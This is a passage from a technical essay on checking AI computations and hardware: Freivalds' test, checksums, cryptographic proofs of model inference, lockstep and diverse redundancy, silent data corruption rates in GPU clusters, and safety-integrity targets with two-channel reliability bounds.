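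Text generation is awkward for a different reason. A language model writing for one user multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector at a time, and *Maverick* points out that Freivalds' test then saves nothing, because multiplying r by the weights takes as long as repeating the calculation. Wasserman and Blum (1997), in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, proposed a technique that helps here, which is to prepare random numbers in advance and reuse them. For a fixed weight matrix W, the checker can calculate s = rᵀW once. For each later input x and answer y, it only has to test whether

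s · x = r · y

With n = 8192, this takes about 33,000 operations instead of 134 million, and the checker never has to read the weights again.

But the checker must keep r secret for as long as it uses r. If r begins with 3 and 5, an attacker who knows this can add 5 to the first entry of y and subtract 3 from the second, and y will still pass the test. The same attack works if the accelerator can change its answer after the checker reveals r. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* therefore requires the module to freeze C before it draws r. The module must also tie the check to recorded copies of A and B. Otherwise it might check one product and then use another.

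### What rounding lets through

Floating-point arithmetic makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the chip works perfectly, so the checker has to accept differences up to some tolerance.

Suppose the entries of an 8192 × 8192 product lie between 1 and 2, and the accelerator rounds each one correctly to a 16-bit number with ten binary places. Each entry is then off by at most 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Each entry of Cr adds up roughly 4,096 of these errors, which partly cancel, leaving a total error of typically about 0.018. The checker has to compare 8,192 such totals, so even with a tolerance of five times that, 0.09, it would reject about one correct product in 200.

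A malicious accelerator could now add 0.01 to one entry in every row. That is 20 times the largest rounding error that correct hardware would produce, but well within the tolerance. More trials barely help, because the difference falls within the tolerance for almost every choice of r.

Ji and colleagues analyse a version of the test that draws r from a normal distribution. Let ε be the tolerance, and let σ be the size of the error in the worst row, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared errors. A wrong product passes with probability at most

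2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the error is 100 times the tolerance, the bound is 0.8 per cent. If they are equal, it is 68 per cent, and for an error a tenth as large as the tolerance it is practically 100 per cent. The test is therefore good at finding a flipped high-order bit and nearly useless against small, carefully chosen errors.

Small random errors rarely change what an AI model does, but a small deliberate error might, for instance when two candidate words have almost the same score. If manufacturers published exact rounding rules, a checker could recompute individual entries of a matrix product bit for bit. Freivalds' test would still need a tolerance, because rounded products do not add up exactly. Only whole-number (or fixed-point) arithmetic allows an exact test that takes little computation.

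### Checksums inside the multiplication

An older method adds the check to the matrices. In the Huang–Abraham scheme, which Ji and colleagues describe, A gets an extra row containing the sum of each column, and B gets an extra column containing the sum of each row. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives C with an additional row and column, which should contain C's column and row sums. If one entry of C is wrong, the sums for its row and column fail to match, so the chip can locate the entry and correct it. For n = 8192, the extra row and column add only about 0.02 per cent to the multiplication.

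This amounts to Freivalds' test with a vector r that contains only ones. Because r never changes, some errors always pass. Ji and colleagues give the example

A = [2 3; 3 4], B = [1 −6; 1 6], AB = [5 6; 7 6]

where semicolons separate the rows. If a memory fault swaps the columns of the product, the result is [6 5; 6 7]. Its row sums are still 11 and 13, and its column sums are still 12 and 12. In Freivalds' test, this wrong answer passes only when r is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so each trial catches it half the time.

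Checksums take little computation and protect against random faults, but not against an attacker. An attacker can pick four matrix entries at the corners of a rectangle, add 1 to two opposite corners and subtract 1 from the other two, and every row and column sum stays the same.

### Repeating a random sample

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products, but a trusted machine can check any repeatable calculation by redoing part of it. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would redo small pieces on the spot. Alternatively, a developer can save intermediate results and let an inspector choose later which steps to repeat.

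*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It records cryptographic fingerprints of the values that pass between blocks of the model, then reruns randomly chosen blocks in trusted hardware. This slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, or roughly 90 to 150 terabytes per million.

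Xia and colleagues also mention having several providers run the same job, with a referee to settle disputes. If two providers get different results after a million steps, they can compare fingerprints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. After about 20 comparisons they find the first step on which they disagree, and the referee has to repeat only that step. The method needs only one honest provider, but it fails if all of them collude, and it requires honest providers to get exactly the same bits.

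### Cryptographic proofs of an AI calculation

The provider of an AI model can also send a proof that the model's calculation was done correctly, so that nobody has to repeat any of it. Most systems that can handle large language models use the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the provider wants to prove that

v = Σ g(x₁, …, xₘ)

where g is a polynomial and the sum runs over all 2^m combinations of zeros and ones. The provider first sends a polynomial g₁(X), obtained by setting x₁ to X and adding up over all the other variables. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v, picks a random number c, and asks for a proof that the sum with x₁ = c equals g₁(c). Each round removes one variable. After m rounds, the verifier has to check only a single value of g.

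If v is false, the provider must send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so when the verifier chooses at random from q numbers, a wrong polynomial goes undetected with probability at most d/q in each round. These systems often use a q of about 2^254. For an 8192 × 8192 matrix product, a random combination of all the entries reduces to one sum of 8,192 terms, which takes 13 rounds to check.

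The provider also has to fix the weights and intermediate values in advance with commitments, which are short fingerprints that it cannot later match to different values. Functions other than multiplication and addition usually rely on tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

Most of the figures below come from Xia and colleagues. The two for Sampled Layerwise Proofs come from *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026).

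| System | Largest model in the test | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 270 million parameters | A 1,024-token prompt | 1,278 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs, full coverage | 1.1 billion | A very short text | 1,256 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Near zero, in a test with 7 billion parameters |
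| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step with 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion | Generated text | 0.019 seconds per token | Not given |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs, partial coverage | 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces of the calculation | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds |

Attestable proves 53 tokens per second on a single H100, while the other systems for which Xia and colleagues give comparable rates prove roughly 1 to 3. Its prover works directly with the 8-bit integer multiplications that AI chips do quickly. Proving training still adds much more overhead. For one VeriLoRA step on a model with seven billion parameters, Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of about 11,000 times compared with running the step alone.

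The 70-billion-parameter result is impressive engineering but weak evidence that any one answer was computed correctly. Lim and Yong's system always proves the first and last pieces of the calculation and picks three of the other 161 at random. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, the proof covers it with probability 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. It would take 160 independent audits to have a 95 per cent chance of covering that error at least once.

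The provider also must not be able to predict the sample. In a simpler version, the fingerprints of the intermediate values determine which pieces the system proves. A cheating provider can then alter a value, look at the sample, and try again if it includes the altered part. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. With the 70-billion-parameter settings, a provider with one wrong piece would need 1.02 attempts on average to get a sample that misses it. To prevent this, an outside party supplies a random number after the provider has registered one set of fingerprints.

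### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of this kind removes the accelerator that ran the model from the trusted computing base. The verifier's computer and software remain in it, and the software may contain mistakes. Xia and colleagues found that the version of zkLLM they modified did not tie the proof to the actual weights, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

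Some systems also depend on secret numbers from a setup procedure, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally, which is fine for measuring speed but not for a treaty. A large enough quantum computer would break proofs based on elliptic curves, but proofs based on hash functions should remain secure.

Lim and Yong prove statements about a fixed-point copy of the model. On TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model in their tests, the copy and the floating-point original produced the same next token only about 85 per cent of the time, over 334,705 positions. If a company answers its customers with the floating-point model and then proves a run of the copy, the proof does not show that the customers' answers were right. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can also choose weights that make a nominally large model behave like a much smaller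 one, and the proof of its calculations will still be valid.

| Method | What it catches | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | Any wrong matrix product, apart from errors within the tolerance | The checker's processor, its copies of the matrices, and the secrecy of r |
| Checksums | Most random faults | The circuit that compares the sums, and the absence of anyone choosing errors that cancel |
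| Random recomputation | Errors that persist or recur | The machine that repeats the work, the saved inputs, and an unpredictable sample |
| Cryptographic proof | Any false step it covers | The verifier's software and processor, the cryptography and any setup, and the match between the encoded calculation and the intended one |

None of these methods can detect wrong inputs. If somebody loads a different model's weights before the fingerprinting starts, every later calculation can still be correct.

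The verifier's processor can be much smaller than an accelerator, but the smallest verified cores would be slow. DeepProve's verifier took about five seconds on server hardware. A core like Ibex running at 100 megahertz would need at least two or three minutes because of its lower clock speed alone, and probably much longer. That delay would be acceptable for checking a licence to deploy a model, but not for checking every answer the model gives.

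### Two cores in step

Engineers can also have the hardware do each calculation twice. In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs, and the pair appears to software as a single core. Infineon sells such chips for cars. *SafeLS* (2023), which describes a lockstep version of a RISC-V core, explains that duplication alone does not satisfy safety standards. They also require protection against common-cause failures, in which one fault or attack defeats several supposedly independent components at once. For example, if a voltage drop makes both cores skip the same instruction, their outputs still agree. Designers therefore often run one core a few cycles behind the other, so that a disturbance hits them at different points in the program.

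Two cores can reveal an error, but correcting it by majority vote requires a third. A system with only two needs a safe way to respond when they disagree. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment is described below, give two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways also used pairs of programs, and turned the signals red when the two disagreed.

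Identical cores share every design error. One remedy is to use cores from different makers, as in flexHEG's option of having three guarantee processors vote. This works only if the makers don't make the same design errors.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the answers against those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

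Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines that differ by only 0.0000015, and a comparison of limited precision may treat them as equal. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and capable people got them wrong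 in the same way. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.

Their counts also show how much voting would have helped. The average program failed on about 702 of the million inputs. If three programs had been picked at random, at least two of them would have failed together on about 37. That nineteenfold improvement would be worthwhile for many projects, but the number would have been about one if the failures had been independent.

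The experiment used one problem and fairly short programs of at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result applies to all software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the technique has nevertheless become attractive again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Versions from one language model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 students.

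### Do different chips fail differently?

No comparable experiment with processors appears to exist, since 27 independent chip designs would be extremely expensive. The nearest evidence is errata, the lists of design errors that manufacturers publish after a chip goes on sale. *RemembERR* collected those for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Intel's 2,057 entries described only 743 different bugs, and AMD's 506 described 385. Some bugs are repeated within a single document, but bugs also recur across documents, presumably because designers reuse circuits. Two generations of Intel processor are therefore a poor choice for a vote. The counts do not show how often Intel and AMD make the same mistake.

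Chips from different makers can share a weakness. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm because all three had adopted speculative execution. A single physical cause can also affect several components at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed after one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The choice of supplier matters more when sabotage is possible. *ResiLogic* (2024) warns that a malicious vendor or an unreliable factory may undermine redundancy, and recommends using different circuits for the same function, preferably from different vendors. Different brands may not be enough, because TSMC makes the leading AI chips for both Nvidia and AMD.

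Diversity almost certainly helps, but nobody can say by how much. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. The same problem would arise for hardware, because two highly reliable chips would almost never fail together during any feasible test.

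### When honest chips disagree

Repeating AI work on another maker's accelerator is also an unreliable check because the chips' matrix units follow different rounding rules, so two correct chips can return different results for the same matrix multiplication. In a language model, this difference can lead one chip to choose a different word. The two chips then continue from different texts, and comparing the rest of their output is pointless.

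A better check is to give both chips the same text at every step and compare their scores for the next word, as Lim and Yong did when they compared their fixed-point model with the original. The comparison still needs a tolerance, so small deliberate errors can pass, as they can in Freivalds' test. A tolerance can also cause faults. Rounding had caused false disagreements in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer a function for comparing numbers with limited precision. That limited precision then contributed to the mistake with cosines.

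Results from different processors are easy to compare when they are whole numbers or a plain yes or no. A proof checker returns a yes or no, so processors from different makers can check the same proof without rounding differences affecting the comparison. Repeating a whole training run on a second maker's accelerators would double the computing bill, so it makes more sense to repeat a small sample there and use cheaper checks for the rest.

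### Results that can wait, and actions that cannot

Result checking helps most with finished results, such as a proof, a chip design or a trained model. These are just as useful an hour later, so their owner can hold them back until the checks are complete. For any claim the checks fully cover, the owner then doesn't have to trust the thousands of accelerators that produced the result, only a much smaller checker and the record of the inputs.

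A gate has less time for such checks. A DNA synthesiser could wait 20 minutes for a proof that the screening network had run correctly, but a car could not wait that long to brake. Even when there is enough time, some circuit has to act on the result, and if it releases the chemicals after a failed check, no later check can undo the release. The gate's processor therefore still has to be trustworthy, which could be achieved with a proof of its design, diverse copies that refuse by default, or both.

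Checks on results do not protect secrets. A chip can return every product correctly while sending a copy of the weights somewhere else, or leak a secret key by taking slightly longer whenever a bit of the key is 1. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the person who verifies it, but the machine that runs the model usually still has them. Lim and Yong's proofs add no masking, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay hidden even from the verifier.

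A recorder can miss undeclared work, and cryptographic proofs reveal such work no better than flexHEG's recomputation does. Lim and Yong note that even a proof of every piece of a calculation does not establish how much physical computing took place, so a limit on training still depends on evidence from the hardware.

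## Combining proofs with hardware failure rates

A theorem about the signature program contains no probabilities, but the chip that runs the program will eventually make a mistake, at a time nobody can predict. To decide how far to trust the two together, an engineer has to treat the theorem as one part of a risk calculation and then estimate the other parts.

### Adding up the ways to fail

Suppose the signature program has a proof that reaches down to its machine code, and a customer asks how likely it is to carry out a forged request in the next ten years. The theorem rules this out if four conditions hold: the specification expresses what the customer wants, the proof tool accepts only valid proofs, the chip's design matches the ISA used in the proof, and no physical fault corrupts the result. A violation therefore requires at least one of the conditions to fail. Let S stand for a wrong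 specification, T for an unsound proof tool, D for a design that deviates from the ISA, and F for an undetected physical fault. Then

P(violation) ≤ P(S) + P(T) + P(D) + P(F)

because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true even if the four are related, so nobody has to show that they are independent. The bound is usually pessimistic, since a faulty multiplier may never affect a forged request. It also depends on a complete list. A stolen key belongs under S, but somebody who loads a different program would need a fifth term.

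A proof about the processor's circuit reduces P(D) without changing P(S) or P(F), so how useful it is depends on how large P(D) is compared with the other terms.

Engineers can measure P(F) by running many chips and counting errors, but P(S) can only express how strongly an informed person doubts the specification, which is either right or wrong and offers no repeated trials to count. P(T) and P(D) are also judgements of this kind, although past bugs in proof tools and published errata give some guidance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat confidence this way, so someone who is 95 per cent confident in the assurance work on a system gives it a 5 per cent chance of containing faults. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) uses the probability that software is imperfect to connect a correctness proof to a failure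 rate. Rushby also lists the ways formal verification can go wrong and suggests how an assessor might weight them.

A customer who buys one device can add measured failure rates and degrees of belief together, but a government that deploys 100,000 should keep them separate. If each device has a 1 per cent chance of a random fault, about 1,000 of them will have one, at different times and places. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the specification is wrong, probably none of the devices will be affected, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100,000 will have the same flaw at the same time.

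### One failure in a billion hours

Chip engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. These rates can be added, so ten chips of 5 FIT each have a combined rate of 50 FIT.

Take a chip that produces undetected errors at 100 FIT, or 10^−7 per hour. The number is only an illustration, but a realistic one for a carefully designed processor: Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, cite a target of 114 FIT for silent errors in IBM's Power4. A data centre with 100,000 such accelerators should expect

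10^5 × 10^−7 = 0.01 errors per hour

or one wrong result every 100 hours. During a training run of 90 days it would have about 22. A single proof checker with the same error rate, running continuously for ten years, or 87,600 hours, has a chance of

87,600 × 10^−7 ≈ 0.9 per cent

of ever making an error. A claim about what the AI model computes has to survive regular hardware errors, while a claim that rests on one small checker probably never meets one.

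A second checker reduces the risk further, provided the device accepts a proof only when both agree. Proof checkers answer yes or no, so two wrong answers to the same question always match, and the pair fails if both go wrong on the same proof. Suppose each proof takes an hour to check. If the faults were independent, the chance of this happening at some point in ten years would be

87,600 × (10^−7)² ≈ 9 in 10 billion

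Suppose, however, that 1 per cent of faults hit both checkers at once, for instance through a shared power supply. The chance of such a common-cause failure in ten years is then

0.01 × 87,600 × 10^−7 ≈ 9 in 100,000

which is about 100,000 times larger than the independent term. The pair is still a hundred times better than one checker, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from whatever the two have in common. A third checker on the same power supply would hardly change it. Separating the supplies might. Programs written by different people also share more failures than independence predicts, as Knight and Leveson found, so the 1 per cent should come from evidence about the actual pair and not from habit.

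The independent term is also tiny only if someone acts on the first disagreement between the checkers. If one checker developed a permanent fault and its owner ignored the warnings, the second could fail years later with no working checker to reveal the error. The chance that both develop a fault within ten years is 0.9 per cent squared, or 8 in 100,000, which is nearly as large as the common-cause term.

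The sum can now include the chance of a serious mistake in each part of the system. Invented but plausible figures are 2 per cent for the specification, 0.1 per cent for the proof tool, and 1 per cent for an unverified processor design.

| Arrangement | Specification | Proof tool | Design | Physical faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unverified checker | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
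| Two unverified checkers of the same design | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% | 3.1% |
| One verified checker | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Two verified checkers | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.2% |

With these numbers, verifying the circuit helps about as much as buying a second chip. Once the owner has done both, halving the doubt about the specification would reduce the total risk more than removing all the other risks. Somebody who trusts the specification more, or the processor's designers less, will reach a different conclusion, but the table shows which judgement the conclusion depends on.

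### Silent errors in real data centres

Most hardware failures are easy to notice because they crash something. Silent data corruption is more dangerous for a guarantee because the program finishes normally with a wrong result. Until a few years ago, engineers mainly blamed stray particles for it. Operators of large server fleets have since found that defective chips that passed factory tests are a bigger cause.

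Dixit and colleagues described one such chip at Facebook. Core 59 of a server's processor calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1^52 correctly. A program that used this calculation to work out file sizes wrongly treated some files as empty and left them out of a database. Facebook had tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of processors with silent errors. Google's engineers reported in the same year that they had found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

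The early evidence for AI accelerators came from training logs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions to the Llama 3 run, and Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* also cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The Llama run took about 21 million GPU-hours, so six events amount to roughly 290 FIT (failures per billion device-hours), not counting errors that nobody noticed.

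Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues give much better figures from Google's fleet in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025). They estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, with a range of 345 to 1,857 among the platforms of the last two generations. To measure how often a defective accelerator produces wrong outputs, they inserted checks into thousands of training workloads, covering 1 per cent of the running time. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days.

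Multiplying the two figures gives an average of about 900 FIT across all chips, if nobody removed the defective ones. If the errors come from one chip in a thousand, a single checker has a 99.9 per cent chance of making no errors of this kind in ten years and a 0.1 per cent chance of making about 80. The average works out to 0.08 errors per checker, which could be misread as a chance of nearly 8 per cent that any given checker will make one. Rechecking a proof on a different chip is therefore much better than rechecking it on the same one. The average is a reasonable guide for a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, because about 100 of them will be defective.

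Factory tests and burn-in do not solve the problem. On one Google server platform, testing after installation but before any real work found only 12 per cent of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29 per cent, and crashes and other suspicious signs revealed 49 per cent. Checks inside users' own software found the remaining 10 per cent. When Google returned selected chips to their makers, 36 per cent of the faults could not be reproduced.

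*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 of its interruptions, or 5.5 per cent, and the engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta does not give the length of the job, but it can be estimated from the overall rate of interruptions, 2.3 per day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the 37 events correspond to about 650 failures per billion GPU-hours (650 FIT).

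*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that looks for errors during training. It calculates checksums for a sample of the matrix products and recalculates any products that look suspicious. It also compares results that training calculates twice anyway. In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about 510 FIT, and slowed training by less than 1 per cent. Only three incidents had caused a visible failure. One incident came from a single flipped bit in high-bandwidth memory that the error-correcting code did not report. A proof about an accelerator would normally assume that the code reports such errors.

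| Source | Fleet | How the errors came to light | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-PRISM*, on Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs for 54 days | Interrupted training | 290 FIT |
| Mitra and colleagues | Google's data centres | Tests of the fleet, then checks on defective accelerators | 900 FIT if defective chips stay in use |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Interrupted training, including other numerical problems | 650 FIT if servers hold eight GPUs |
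| Lei and colleagues | 35 million GPU-hours | Sampled checks during training | 510 FIT |

The rates are closer than expected from such different methods, but they don't count quite the same thing. One incident may involve many wrong results, and Lei and colleagues' figure is a minimum because they sampled. At 510 FIT, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 20 hours. Salpekar and colleagues expect ordinary failures much more often at that scale, every 18 minutes, but silent failures, unlike ordinary ones, don't stop the job.

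FIT arithmetic assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but the evidence casts doubt on this. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, but 40 per cent appeared only after about a year. Once a GPU began to make silent errors, it usually made more of them over time. The paper doesn't give the size of the fleet, so it provides no overall rate, but it does show that a checker's error rate in its first year is a poor guide to its rate in its tenth. In Lei and colleagues' deployment, the rate fell from 13 incidents in the first half to five in the second because the engineers kept removing faulty GPUs.

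The faults also depend on the data. One of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs failed only when multiplying numbers in certain ranges. When the team repeated the work that had exposed a fault, the error came back every time on some GPUs and about once in 100 million attempts on others. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million hours of gate-level GPU simulation, in which single-bit flips were a minority of the corruptions. An engineer who tests a checker by flipping one bit at a time will therefore overestimate how well it handles real defects.

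New types of chip bring new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the problems Meta had to resolve on AMD's MI350X. Meta's training losses on AMD and Nvidia GPUs are now within 0.3 per cent of each other, which is good evidence that training works, but individual errors could easily go unnoticed.

### Targets in functional safety

Industries that rely on electronics for safety have long set limits on failure rates. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that works continuously, level 3 allows 10 to 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, and level 4 allows 1 to 10. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, recommends fewer than 10 failures per billion hours from random hardware faults that could defeat a car's most critical functions, such as steering.

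Commercial aircraft have a stricter target. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected over the combined life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of about 10^−9 failures per hour, or 1 FIT. They tentatively suggest 10^−12 per hour for AI systems that could threaten human existence.

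These limits apply to dangerous failures of a whole safety function, so a chip can have a higher error rate if something catches most of its errors. For example, if a second core detects 99 per cent of the errors of a 500 FIT processor, 5 FIT remain undetected. A gate on a DNA synthesiser could therefore reach the car industry's figure with ordinary components. But the undetected 1 per cent consists largely of common-cause failures, so the designer has to justify the claim of 99 per cent detection.

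For design mistakes, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 prescribe methods of development, review and testing rather than requiring engineers to calculate a failure rate. The methods are stricter for higher levels. A chip can therefore meet its numerical target even if every copy has an undiscovered design error. In the sum bound, the numerical target covers F, and the prescribed methods are meant to justify a low P(D).

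### Why testing cannot reach these rates

An engineer might hope to avoid all this by running the finished system for long enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why that fails. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it survives another n hours is only about one half. The calculation is short. Suppose every constant failure rate λ seemed equally plausible beforehand. A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn), and averaging over all rates gives

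P(no failure in the next t hours) = n / (n + t)

which is one half when t = n. Support for a rate of 10^−9 per hour therefore takes about 10^9 hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies on test, it would still take more than a century. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about software in 1993, and so did Butler and Finelli.

A large enough fleet can measure the rate of random physical faults. A hundred thousand accelerators accumulate a billion hours in about 14 months, and each chip is a separate trial because it has its own defects. The results still have to be checked, since an unnoticed error would be counted as a success. More copies help much less with a design error, which they all share. If the signature program fails only when an interrupt arrives in one particular clock cycle, all the copies may run for years without meeting that case,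 until a customer installs an unusual network card that triggers it every day.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with earlier confidence that the system has no faults. If an assessor is already 95 per cent confident, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. They propose using this in stages. For example, the few copies of a new device in its first year might need to run for 100,000 hours in total, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough to support. A first year without failures would then support a prediction for the second, when there are more copies. Each prediction assumes that the future resembles the past, so a software update or a new kind of attacker can invalidate it.

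Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a circuit has no design errors should also give it at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing because of one, however long it runs. A low failure rate doesn't justify the same confidence, since any rate above zero eventually produces a failure. A proof supports the stronger claim, but only for the design. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* considers how an assessor might use experience with similar systems to justify believing that a system has no design errors.

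### A tested system beside one that may be perfect

Two devices, called channels, could guard the same DNA synthesiser, and either could refuse an order. Channel A is a sophisticated screening program that missed one dangerous sequence in 1,000 during testing. Channel B is a small verified circuit that compares each order with a list. Multiplying their failure rates would be wrong, because a sequence that is hard for one channel to catch may also be hard for the other.

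Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for a second channel simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail on any input. Let pfd be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen dangerous order, and pnp the probability that B is not perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pfd × pnp

A and B can both fail only if B is imperfect, which has probability pnp. For that case, the proof assumes the worst, that B fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is then pfd, the same as for A alone, because a flaw in B does not change how A handles a random order. The overall probability that both fail is therefore at most pnp × pfd.

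If pfd is 1 in 1,000 and pnp is 1 in 100, the pair misses a dangerous order with probability at most 1 in 100,000. Testing doesn't have to establish that bound directly, because tests support the pfd figure and a proof supports the pnp figure. The bound holds even if the same orders are difficult for both A and B. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the necessary evidence as practical to obtain and the formula as simple enough for any engineer to use.

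The theorem has several conditions, and some are hard to meet for AI hardware:

- Either channel must be able to make the system safe by itself, which is easier in a synthesiser than in a moving car.
- The orders must resemble the ones used to test A.
- B must be perfect with respect to the real requirement. A flawless circuit that compares orders with an incomplete list is not perfect in this sense.
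- The assessor must know the two probabilities, or have beliefs about them that are independent.

The last condition is often false. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues), the researchers point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. If both teams received the same incomplete list of dangerous sequences, for example, learning that A is worse than expected should also lower one's opinion of B. A cautious assessor can add a separate term for such shared mistakes. If its probability is 1 in 1,000, the bound becomes

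0.001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00101

and the shared list accounts for 99 per cent of it. The theorem removes the need to assume independence between the channels' failures, but it can't help with a mistake in the common instructions.

No physical chip is perfect, so the claim of perfection can only be about B's design, and random faults in B need an extra term. That term is small, since at 100 FIT the chance of a fault during a one-second check is about 3 in 100 billion. Zhao and colleagues also study a "quasi-perfect" second channel, whose failure probability is so close to zero that it hardly matters. This is a more natural description of real hardware.

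This arrangement suits AI because A can be as complicated as its designers like. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI speculative and recommend putting simpler, conventionally engineered guards around AI components instead. A small verified gate is one such guard, and using it reduces how much anyone has to trust the accelerators, but only for harms that a simple gate can detect.

### When an attacker chooses the fault

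The calculations so far assume that physical faults occur at random, but the voltage attack on the signature program caused them deliberately. If a checker runs at 100 megahertz and has 100 undetected errors per billion hours, the chance of an accidental error in any given clock cycle is about 3 in 10^19. If a well-timed voltage drop works once in every 100 attempts, an attacker who tries once per second has a 95 per cent chance of success within 300 seconds. The measured failure rate is accurate for random errors, but it can't be used to estimate the attacker's chance of success.

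Random defects can help an attacker. Core 59 gave the same wrong answer to the same calculation every time. An owner of 100,000 accelerators probably has about 100 defective ones, and could search them for a fault that makes an operation counter read low or a comparison succeed when it should fail. Small guarantee processors should have fewer defects because they have less circuitry, but their owner can keep looking for as long as the treaty lasts. Security therefore depends on the worst device the owner has, not the average defect rate, because the owner chooses which device does the sensitive work.

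The same problem affects the theorem about two channels. An attacker with a copy of the screening program can search for a dangerous sequence that it misses and submit only that one. For this attacker, pfd is 1 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the bound rises to pnp, or 1 per cent. Channel B's proof still helps because it covers every input, including the attacker's. But if the attacker can also disturb B's power supply, the proof no longer describes what B does. Software alone can sometimes cause such physical faults, as in Rowhammer attacks.

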